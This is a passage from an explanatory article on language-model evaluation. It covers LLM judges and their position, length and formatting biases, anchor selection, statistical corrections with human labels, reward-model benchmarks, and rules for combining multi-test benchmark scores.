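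Arena depends on trust, which discourages crude favouritism because a proven case could ruin the company. This gives less protection against practices that outsiders can't see. Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so others can check how it turns votes into scores. But Singh and colleagues found that the released data leaves out comparisons involving private models, so outsiders can't check how many attempts a paying customer had or whether other developers got the same chance.

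## Language models as judges

Collecting 500 human verdicts takes time and money, and the shop would need new ones after every change to its assistant. An automatic judge can compare the same answers in minutes. If each comparison takes 1,500 tokens, having Claude Opus 4.6 read all 500 pairs in both orders costs about $7.50, plus a little for the verdicts, at the April 2026 price given in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a study of 21 automatic judges. The shop also has to check how closely the judge's verdicts match its customers' preferences, since those are what it wants to measure.

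### One comparison, step by step

The evaluator starts with a judge prompt, which defines "better" and sets the form of the verdict. Its wording can matter more than the choice of judge. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues gave judges pairs of answers in which only one was correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the correct answer 68% of the time with Arena-Hard's judge prompt and 59% with AlpacaEval's. GPT-4o mini, a much cheaper model, reached 63% with the Arena-Hard prompt. One likely reason for the Arena-Hard prompt's better results is that it tells the judge to work out its own answer before comparing the other two.

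The judge then reads a customer's message and the two answers, labelled A and B. Arena-Hard allows five verdicts: A is much better, A is slightly better, the two are about equal, B is slightly better, or B is much better. Because some judges favour an answer because of its position, the evaluator swaps the answers and asks again. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tests a rule for combining the two verdicts. If the judge prefers the same answer both times, that answer wins. Otherwise, the result is a tie.

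Suppose the judge prefers the shop's new version in both orders on 220 of the 500 messages, and the old version in both orders on 170. On the other 110 it picks whichever answer comes first. With those as ties, the new version's win rate is

(220 + 110/2) / 500 = 55%

If the shop had asked the judge only once per message and always put the new version first, the new version's win rate would have been 66%. If the shop had always put it second, the win rate would have been 44%, and the shop would have kept the old version. Choosing the order at random would also have given about 55%, but the shop wouldn't have learned that the judge's choice changed with the order on 22% of the messages.

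When a benchmark includes many models, the evaluator usually picks one anchor model, compares the others with it, and ranks them by their win rates against it. This avoids comparing every pair, which for 22 models would mean 231 pairs instead of 21.

A judge can be wrong about many individual answers and still rank models well. Frick and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with 16,038 Arena votes on 20 models. GPT-4o agreed with only 67.7% of the votes that weren't ties, yet its ranking of the models had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with the voters' ranking. Errors that favour no particular model mostly leave the order unchanged, as with the accidental mistakes of Arena's visitors.

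### From MT-Bench to the judges of 2026

MT-Bench (2023) had GPT-4 grade answers to multi-turn questions from 1 to 10, or choose the better of two answers. It also collected verdicts from human experts, which researchers still use to test new judges. AlpacaEval (2023) compares each model's answers to single requests with those of an anchor model. GPT-4 Turbo became both the anchor and the judge. The judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. Arena-Hard (2024) also compares models with an anchor, but it uses harder prompts and asks for a verdict on a five-step scale.

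The designs are still used in 2026, with newer prompts and judges. Arena-Hard 2.0 has 500 technical prompts and 250 creative writing prompts. In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues tested judges including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which they count among widely deployed judges, and newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

### Taking length out of AlpacaEval

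AlpacaEval's developers originally did not correct its score for answer length because people also tend to prefer longer answers. Without a correction, the score was easy to inflate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when asked for as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when asked to be concise.

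Their remedy is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts:

log-odds that the model wins = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m × tanh(L / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

Here θ_m and θ_b are the general strengths of the model and the anchor. L is how much longer the model's answer is than the anchor's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ_m is the effect of length on this model's results. Because tanh levels off at −1 and 1, a huge difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The last term accounts for differences in prompt difficulty. γ_x is the difficulty of prompt x for the anchor, and ψ_m and ψ_b set how strongly that difficulty affects each model.

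To get the length-controlled win rate, the evaluator sets L to zero, calculates the chance of winning on each prompt and averages the results. Suppose on some prompt the first and last terms add to 0.2, φ_m is 0.6, and the model's answer is longer by one standard deviation. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the length term adds 0.6 × 0.76, or 0.46, to the log-odds. The predicted chance of winning is 66% with the length term and 55% without it.

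Arena's style control estimates one length effect for all models, but here each model has its own. Dubois and colleagues fit the models separately so that adding a new one leaves the old scores unchanged. A developer could exploit this by shortening answers wherever the model does badly, since the fit would then attribute the losses to length and remove them from the score. A small penalty on φ_m makes this harder.

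With length control, GPT-4 Turbo's scores under the concise and detailed instructions moved much closer together, to 41.9% and 51.6%. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the anchor's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation with Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for this improvement is modest (p = 0.07). Arena's voters also favored longer answers, so the higher correlation suggests that the judge had given length more weight than they did, not that length should have no weight.

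Controlling for length doesn't stop deliberate cheating. Researchers have shown that a program can reach a high win rate on AlpacaEval by answering every prompt with the same text, written to confuse the judge.

### How far judges agree with people

Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges from nine providers on three sets of comparisons, for about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with the human experts 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Every judge's raw agreement was 33.8 to 41.3 points higher than its kappa.

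The study puts this gap down to chance agreement, but chance can't account for all of it. With three equally common verdicts, two raters would agree by luck a third of the time, and correcting 85% for that gives

(0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78

The best judge's kappa was 0.51. The raw agreement figure excludes every comparison that the experts called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. Much of the gap between the two therefore probably comes from judges and people disagreeing about what counts as a tie, as human raters also do with each other. When people did pick a winner, the judges usually picked the same one. A figure such as "85% agreement" is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were handled.

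Results on MT-Bench are also a weak predictor of how a judge will do elsewhere. The same judges' scores are much further apart on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers in which one is objectively correct.

| Judge | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.4 points |
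| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 5.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 8.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.44 | 0.58 | 12.5 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 19.2 points |

Of the 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and second from last on JudgeBench. It seems to match people's taste fairly well but to be poor at spotting errors. That could be acceptable for choosing between two greetings, but not for checking returns deadlines. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that have it, so some of the newer judges may do better in normal use.

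### Position bias

Every pair of answers appeared in both orders, so a judge with no position bias would give the first answer 50% of the wins. The last column of the table shows how far each judge was from 50%. The gap ranges from almost nothing to 19 points, and newer or more expensive judges aren't always less biased. GPT-5.4's gap was 8.3 points, compared with 4.5 for GPT-4o.

Repeating a comparison in the same order won't reveal position bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would agree with itself every time. When Norman and colleagues repeated the judgments of Qwen 3 8B, its reliability was 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even though it had the strongest position bias of all the judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 with a position bias of 12.5 points.

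The share of verdicts that change after a swap is also worth reporting, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in the overall bias. For the median judge, it was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. For GPT-4o mini, it rose from 13% to 38%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench.

Soumik, by contrast, found almost no position bias in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the test used pairs of identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie. Position is more likely to matter when two answers differ and are about equally good, so an evaluator should still run each pair in both orders.

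Soumik also found that swapping raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 points on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. Combining swapping with a rubric and step-by-step analysis raised agreement by 7.5 points for Flash and 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4. Flash ended at 71.0% and Sonnet at 69.5%, and Flash cost about a fifteenth as much. These figures are lower than those in the table because they count ties. Some of the gain may come from recording more ties, because the human verdicts include many.

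### Length and formatting

Norman and colleagues found very little length bias. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011. This is surprisingly low because people often prefer longer answers, so a judge that agrees with people should show some correlation with length even if it has no bias of its own.

Soumik's more controlled test gave a different result for some of the same models. It paired each answer with a padded version nearly three times as long, so a fair judge should call a tie. The bias score, which is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version that lacked real content, all five judges chose the complete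 one at least 88% of the time. Length bias therefore persists, but it varies by judge and may show up mainly when the extra words add nothing.

Formatting had a larger effect. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with headings, lists and bold type to plain prose with the same content, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored +0.10. To check whether formatting made the answers better, two people judged 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Thirty pairs is a small sample, but the gap is wide. If preference training teaches the shop's assistant to use more bullet points, a judge like these could give it a higher score for a change that customers would barely notice as an improvement.

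### A judge's own text

A judge may also favour text written by itself or a related model. This is harder to measure than the other biases, because those answers may be better. If a judge prefers its own family's answers 60% of the time, and people shown the same pairs prefer them 55% of the time, only the extra 5 points suggest favouritism.

Research from 2024 found that language models can recognise their own writing and tend to prefer it. But on 50 pairs of answers by Gemini and Claude, Soumik found that judges varied in their preferences and didn't consistently favour their own model family. Soumik also cites work from 2026 in which more capable judges weren't reliably less biased in this way. The evidence doesn't support applying the same correction to all judges.

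The problem is easier to avoid with a judge from a company whose models aren't in the comparison, or with several judges from different companies. If a language model supplied the preference labels for training, the evaluator should also use a different model as judge. Otherwise the test may only show that the assistant has learned the labeling model's preferences.

### The choice of anchor

The choice of anchor, the model that every other model is compared against, can change the ranking. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried each of 22 models as the anchor on Arena-Hard 2.0. They also had five judges compare every pair of models on all 750 prompts, a total of 866,250 judgments, and checked how closely each anchor's ranking matched the ranking from all pairs.

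They measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, with a tau of 0.957, which means about 98% of pairs were in the right order. The worst anchor was OpenAI's o3, at 0.818, or 91% of pairs, even though it was the strongest of the 22 models. Anchors from the bottom of the ranking also did badly, and those in the middle did best.

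A very strong anchor wastes comparisons, because a prompt on which every other model loses to it doesn't help rank those models. As the anchor, o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. On average, two models got different verdicts on only 45% of prompts when compared with o3, versus 61% when compared with o3 Mini, the most informative anchor.

These shares determine how many prompts a test needs. Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts that separate them. Detecting this with a one-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power takes 617 such prompts. The total is then

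617 / 0.45 ≈ 1,370 with o3, or 617 / 0.61 ≈ 1,010 with o3 Mini

and Arena-Hard 2.0 has 750. Using the full five-step verdicts reduces the requirement somewhat, but not to 750.

The anchor also affected how well the rankings matched Arena's. Tau differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst anchors, depending on the judge. When every pair was compared, changing the judge changed tau by 0.18. Even the best judge reached a tau of only 0.51 against Arena's human ranking, which means the two rankings put about three quarters of pairs in the same order. A good anchor brings a ranking closer to the one the judge would produce with unlimited comparisons, but it can't make the judge's preferences match people's.

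The shop can compare its new version directly with the old one, so it doesn't need an outside anchor. With three models, comparing all three pairs takes no more judgments than comparing each with an outside model. For a longer list, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using a model from the middle of the group as the anchor. They found that a trial on 10 prompts was enough to identify the least informative anchors. The anchor has to be updated as models improve, since one that was average in 2024 will lose nearly every comparison with current models.

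### Correcting a judge with human labels

If the evaluator has people judge a sample of the same comparisons, the sample shows how often the judge is wrong. Suppose that, where customers prefer the new version, the judge agrees 85% of the time. This is its sensitivity. Where customers prefer the old version, the judge agrees 75% of the time, which is its specificity. The judge's errors don't cancel, because it mistakes an old-version win for a new-version win more often than the reverse. The correction is

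true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge reports a 60% win rate, the corrected rate is

(0.60 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.60 = 58.3%

The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures the judge's quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to people's. An imperfect judge shrinks the differences between models, and the formula corrects for this. If two models' observed win rates against an anchor differ by 5 points and the judge has the same error rates on both, the true gap is 5 / 0.60 = 8.3 points.

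The formula also increases random error. With 500 messages, the standard error of a 60% win rate is 2.2 points, and the correction raises it to at least 3.7 points. The true figure is higher because the sensitivity and specificity are also estimated from a limited sample. With a J of 0.2, the standard error would be about 11 points, and the result would be nearly useless.

### When the errors differ between models

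The correction takes the least work if the evaluator measures the judge's errors once and reuses those measurements for every model. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this reuse can make the corrected results badly wrong.

Suppose two assistants both give acceptable answers to 58.3% of messages. For the first, the judge has the sensitivity and specificity above, so it reports 60%. The second writes more convincing wrong answers, and the judge's specificity for it is only 65%. The judge then reports

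0.583 × 0.85 + 0.417 × 0.35 = 64.2%

If a judge's error rates differ between two equally good assistants, the assistants can seem, for example, 4 points apart. Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates on the first assistant could then widen the gap to 7 points. This is a realistic danger with preference training, which may change how persuasive a model's mistakes are.

Fiedler tested several corrections on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam whose answer key gives the true result. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38).

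| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead. Correcting them with shared error rates made the mistake much larger and produced an interval that seemed to rule out the true result. Using separate error rates removed this false certainty, but the interval was then too wide to be useful.

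PPI++ starts from the human labels instead and uses the judge only to refine them:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all items − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose people accept 56% of the answers in a sample, and the judge accepts 58% of the same answers and 60% of the full set. The full set seems 2 points better than the sample, so with λ at 0.6 the estimate is 56 + 0.6 × 2 = 57.2%. The method sets λ to reduce random error. When the judge is poor, λ falls towards zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. In the biology test, PPI++ was the only method to put Gemma ahead, although it exaggerated the lead.

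An evaluator should therefore measure J separately for each model before relying on a correction. A clear difference in J means the models don't share the same error rates, but failing to find one doesn't make it safe to assume they do. In mathematics, the same two models were within 0.3 points of each other, and the difference in J could have been zero. The correction using shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

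The shop can avoid much of this problem by comparing its two versions directly, because it then has only one win rate to correct and can measure the judge's errors on that pair. The problem can recur if the shop reuses last month's error rates for a new version.

### Testing reward models

A reward model is also an automatic judge. It scores two answers, and the one with the higher score wins. Developers want to know which reward model is best before they pay for a full training run.

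*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts. Each comes with a better and a worse answer, such as working code and the same code with a bug. The reward model gets a point when it scores the better answer higher, so guessing gives 50%. The researchers chose pairs with a checkable difference partly because people disagree so much on ordinary preference data that accuracy tops out at 60% to 70%. The easy chat pairs proved too easy for leading models, which scored above 96%. The top open model in the paper's ranking scored only 76.8% on trick pairs, where the worse answer looks polished but responds to a slightly different request.

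A reward model's high benchmark score is useful only if it predicts what happens after training. Frick and colleagues tested this directly for their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. They used each of nine reward models to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimisation. All nine copies were trained on the same 8,000 prompts, with 16 answers to each. For every prompt, the answer that the reward model scored highest became the preferred answer, and one of the others became the rejected one. The researchers then put the nine trained models on Arena with three that had not had this training, and visitors cast 12,190 votes in six days.

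The untrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 1178. Training with five of the reward models raised its score. The best, Athene-RM-70B, took it to 1216, equivalent to winning about 55% of decided votes against the original. Training with the other four lowered the score slightly, including the largest, NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which took it to 1172. Size was a poor guide for InternLM2's reward models too, as the 7-billion-parameter one produced a score of 1204 and the 20-billion-parameter one 1173.

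The best predictor of the final Arena scores was accuracy, the share of individual human votes that a reward model got right, with a correlation of 0.77. Using a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories instead of its average accuracy raised the correlation to 0.80, perhaps because training can exploit any weak spot. Among the tests with answer keys, mathematics was the best predictor.

A reward model's accuracy in ranking 20 existing language models predicted almost nothing about how well it worked for training. Errors on single answers average out when a judge ranks whole models, but training uses the individual comparisons, and each error pushes the model toward a worse answer. A judge that is good enough for a leaderboard may therefore be a bad source of rewards.

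RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome. RewardBench may still be useful, because the researchers had picked reward models that already did well on it, and a test often stops predicting within such a narrow group. With only nine reward models, a 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the best of many measures will look better than it is. Some of the researchers had also helped develop the two Athene reward models that came first and second, although the voters couldn't see which model was which.

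*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, most of them new requests from real users. In most categories, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Another category has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without scoring some right answers much higher than others.

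The usefulness of a reward model benchmark depends on what the reward model is for. To test best-of-n sampling, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their results on this task. *RM-Bench* (2024) had found a similar link for code and mathematics with an older language model.

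The scores were much less useful for reinforcement learning. The researchers used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B, which started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with low RewardBench 2 scores gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the average to roughly 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, because their developers had built them from a different version of Llama than the one being trained. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, a reward model from the unrelated InternLM2 family had improved a Llama model, so the problem may depend on the training method. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the highest-scoring reward model.

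## Combining many tests into one benchmark

Suppose the shop's customers prefer the new version of its assistant, and a well-checked automatic judge agrees. The new version may still be worse at adding up an order or following a long complaint, and the comparison could miss this because few of the 500 messages depend on those skills. To catch such losses, developers run a suite of tests covering different skills, then usually combine the results into one score. The method they use to combine them can change which model ranks first.

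### Skills that preference training can lower

Raters liked the answers from OpenAI's InstructGPT much better than GPT-3's, but after reinforcement learning InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including SQuAD and DROP, which ask questions about a passage, and translation from French. OpenAI called this an "alignment tax". Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning stage reduced the tax more effectively than raising the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and it kept the raters' approval. The model still trailed GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation.

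The size of the tax depends on the preference data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applied direct preference optimisation with several public datasets to OLMo-2-1B, a small open model that had so far learned only from example answers. These are some of the results, in per cent.

| Test | Before | Tülu's preference data | UltraFeedback | CodePref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C (school science) | 38.1 | 43.6 | 41.8 | 38.4 |
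| HellaSwag (common sense) | 48.5 | 52.4 | 49.8 | 50.5 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 65.7 | 66.2 | 64.1 | 64.4 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 26.1 | 26.3 | 25.9 | 24.0 |
| Average of nine tests | 38.0 | 39.8 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

The average covers nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and common sense. Tülu's data raised all nine scores. UltraFeedback raised the average by half a point but lowered four of the scores. CodePref hardly changed the average, although five scores fell and four rose.

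The largest drop, on GPQA, is the least convincing. Its questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and a model that scores 26% has almost no skill to lose. WinoGrande is better evidence because guessing gives 50% and the model started well above that. Two of the datasets lowered the model's WinoGrande score by more than a point, but this is a small loss in a very small model, and Tülu's data shows that a developer can avoid it.

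### What goes into a suite

HELM, which Stanford researchers launched in 2022, set the pattern for broad benchmark suites. It covers many tasks and measures calibration, fairness, toxicity, efficiency and robustness to small changes in the input, as well as accuracy.

Tülu 3 divided its tests into a development suite, used to choose data and settings, and an unseen suite, kept for the end. The unseen suite measured similar skills with different tests, such as MMLU-Pro in place of MMLU. The split matters because a developer who tries 50 recipes and keeps the one with the best development score is selecting partly for luck and partly for quirks of those tests, like a company that enters many variants on Arena. Once someone changes the recipe because of a result on an unseen test, that test no longer gives a fair measure of the model.

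The Allen Institute kept the practice for its next models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) asks all developers to declare which tests guided their decisions. It reports that gains on OLMo 2's development tests largely carried over to the unseen ones. The researchers could not rule out that rival developers had used the unseen tests during development, so the comparison with other models may be unfair to OLMo 2.

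*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results for the next family's base models, which have had no preference training. Olmo 3 32B scored about the same as Llama 3.1 70B on the development tests in mathematics (61.9 against 62.0) but lower on the unseen one (29.6 against 40.3). In code, its lead over Llama grew from 3 points on the development tests to 10 on the unseen one. The unseen mathematics test revealed a gap that the development tests had not, but one unseen test per skill can't show whether Olmo's mathematics had become too specialised or whether that test simply suits Llama.

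The Olmo 3 suite for finished assistants has 16 tests: four of mathematics, three each of reasoning, coding and knowledge, two of instruction following and one of chat. A second test of the same skill can show differences that the first misses. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 VL 32B score 85.4 and 85.5 on IFEval, an older test of whether answers obey checkable instructions such as a word limit. On IFBench, which uses less familiar instructions, they score 31.3 and 55.1.

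### Four ways to combine the scores

In the Olmo 3 results, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3.1 Think 32B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B are close enough for the choice of rule to matter. The table applies several rules to their 16 scores, using the eight other models in the same comparison when a rule needs them.

| Rule | Olmo 3.1 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 75.9 | 75.1 |
| Average of the six skill averages | 75.4 | 74.5 |
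| Rescaled average | 88.3 | 86.1 |
| Mean win rate | 78% | 82% |

A plain average counts a point on every test equally, so the ranking depends mostly on the tests where models differ most. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, range from 0.3 to 86.3 across the ten models, so that test alone can put two models 5.4 points apart in the average. Scores on PopQA, a test of factual recall, range only from 26.7 to 37.2 and can separate two models by at most 0.7 points. Olmo's lead over Qwen comes from IFBench, where Olmo scores 31 points higher. Without that test, Qwen would lead by 77.6 to 76.5.

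The plain average also gives more weight to skills that have more tests. Mathematics gets a quarter of the weight here and chat a sixteenth, so a model could drop 10 points on chat and only 0.6 on the average. Averaging within each skill first would make that second drop 1.7 points, but it requires deciding which tests belong together. For their base-model suite, Ettinger and colleagues collected 23,000 scores from 70 outside models and grouped tests that ranked those models similarly, then moved a few by hand so that tests in one group had the same format. They also removed tests whose scores were too noisy to guide decisions.

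Rescaling puts every test on a common range before averaging:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

where the lowest and highest are the scores of the worst and best models listed. Each test can now separate two models by the same amount. The cost is that a point on PopQA counts for eight times as much as a point on AIME 2024, even though a narrow range may only mean that the test is bad at telling models apart. The result also depends on the list. If someone adds a model that does terribly on one test, the gaps between all the others on that test shrink. Using fixed end points avoids this, for instance the score from guessing and a perfect score.

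Mean win rate ignores the size of the gaps. It is the share of comparisons a model wins when each test compares it with each other model on the list:

mean win rate = wins / (number of tests × number of other models)

Mean win rate doesn't require anyone to decide how a point on a mathematics test compares with a point on a chat test, but it ignores the size of each win. Olmo's lead over Qwen of 0.2 points on PopQA counts as one win, and so does its lead of 31 points on IFBench. Qwen beats Olmo on nine of the 16 tests, mostly by a few points. Like a plain average, mean win rate counts a skill four times if the suite has four tests of it.

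A latent score treats each test result as a sign of one underlying ability. A common form is

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability, d is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer fits all three from the full table of results, much as a Bradley–Terry fit works from votes. This takes care of the units and can place a model that has missed some tests, as one of the ten here has. Correlated tests are the weak point. If most of the suite measures mathematics, coding and reasoning, θ will mostly describe those, and the fit will treat an independent skill as noise.

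Chat looks like such a skill. In the same results, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scores 92.6 on the MATH test and 26.2 on AlpacaEval, while Qwen 2.5 32B scores 80.2 on MATH and 81.9 on AlpacaEval. No single ability score can describe both models, so a latent score is a poor choice if the main goal is to learn what preference training did.

### When a third model reverses the order

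Another weakness of mean win rate is that adding a model can reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose models A and B take five tests and B beats A on three of them, so B ranks higher. Then someone adds model C, which loses to both on those three tests and scores between them on the other two. A's mean win rate is now 70% and B's is 60%, so A ranks higher, although neither model's scores have changed.

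| | Tests 1 and 2 | Tests 3, 4 and 5 | Wins without C | Wins with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 10 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 10 |
| C | 70 | 70 | | 8 of 10 |

Adding C puts A ahead of B, though neither model's answers have changed. On the two tests that A wins, C scores below A and above B, so A gains two wins and B gains none. On the other three tests, C beats both, so neither gains a win. The plain averages, 62 for A and 60 for B, don't depend on which other models are listed.

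Adding a model to a ranking can reverse the order of two others, and this happens with real models. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 15 models on a history test from HELM by averaging their ranks on accuracy, speed and length of output, a method equivalent to mean win rate. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. The paper then added a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than all the others, but faster than Claude and slower than GPT-3.5. Claude dropped to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects the paper examined.

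A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 shows that no rule for combining tests can guarantee all four of these conditions if it uses only each test's ranking of three or more models: the combined order is consistent, A places above B whenever it does on every test, no single test determines the result, and the order of A and B doesn't depend on other models. Mean win rate fails the last condition. The theorem doesn't apply to a plain average because an average uses the sizes of the scores, which is also why it needs comparable units.

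Majority rule ranks model A above model B if A wins on more tests. Other models' results don't affect that comparison, but the rankings can form a cycle. On HELM's formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen 1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen 1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. Majority rule gave a consistent order in 94% of the nearly 200,000 cases Gordienko and colleagues checked, many of which had only three to five models. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, this fell to 81%. When there is a cycle, they suggest looking for a model that beats every other one and, if there is none, reporting a shortlist of models that each beat every model outside it.

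Another remedy is to calculate every model's win rate against a fixed panel of reference models. Adding a new model then can't change the order of the existing ones, although using a different panel could. HELM Capabilities, HELM's 2025 leaderboard, goes back to averaging scores, which is simpler.

A ranking based on average scores can change with the weight given to each test. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, studied this by replacing some of a test's correct answers with random ones. This narrows the gaps between models on that test without changing their expected order, so it has the same effect as giving the test less weight. They then searched for the combination of replacements that would change the overall ranking most.

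The more a benchmark's tests disagreed about which models were best, the easier its ranking was to change. The correlation between the two was 0.96 across seven benchmarks that average scores and some artificial ones included for comparison. The worst mixture reversed the order of 11% of model pairs on GLUE, an older language benchmark whose tests mostly agree, and 54% on the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose tests are more varied.

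Much of this follows from arithmetic, since the choice of weights can change the models' order whenever the tests rank them differently, and only then. The search was also extreme, because it could leave as little as 1% of a test's answers intact. When Zhang and Hardt required at least half to stay intact, the share of reversed pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13%. In a separate search, they added weaker models to a list of the leaders on each of 11 benchmarks that use mean win rate. On more than half of these benchmarks, some leader could move by at least half the length of the list.

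A suite that covers many skills will therefore have a less stable overall ranking than a narrow one. For a preference-trained model this instability is worth accepting, because a suite of near-identical tests would be stable but would miss the losses in skill it was meant to detect.

### Averages that hide failures

Even on a single test, a high average can hide requests that a model keeps getting wrong. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this problem in *Humanity's First Exam*. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into families of four close variants, and 18 models answered them repeatedly.

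The researchers scored each family under a lenient rule, which requires a model to solve the questions at least once in four tries, and a strict rule, which requires it to answer every variant correctly every time. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and passed every family under the lenient rule. Under the strict rule, they passed an average of 85.8% of families (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict pass rates ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

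The two figures together show how the errors are spread. Take a model that is right 97% of the time and passes 86% of families under the strict rule. All its wrong answers must fall in the other 14%, so within those families it is wrong on about

3 / 14 = 21%

of its answers. A customer whose request belongs to one of these families gets a much less reliable assistant than the 97% suggests. Pictures are the main trouble, with visual perception accounting for 73% of wrong answers. A shop that handles only text may not mind, but one whose customers send photographs of damaged parcels should test those separately.

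Like other adversarial prompts, these questions probably make models look less reliable than they are in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models answered it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd. This selection may also put those five models at a disadvantage. The exam is safer for finding weak spots than for ranking models a point or two apart.

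### One number or a profile

A developer choosing among 100 saved versions of a model needs a single score, if only to decide which ones to examine closely. A buyer choosing between two models has less reason to rely on a single score, because few users need all six skills in the average equally. Olmo 3.1 and Qwen 3, for example, are within a point of each other on the plain average, but Olmo is far ahead on instruction following, while Qwen is ahead on chat, knowledge, coding and reasoning.

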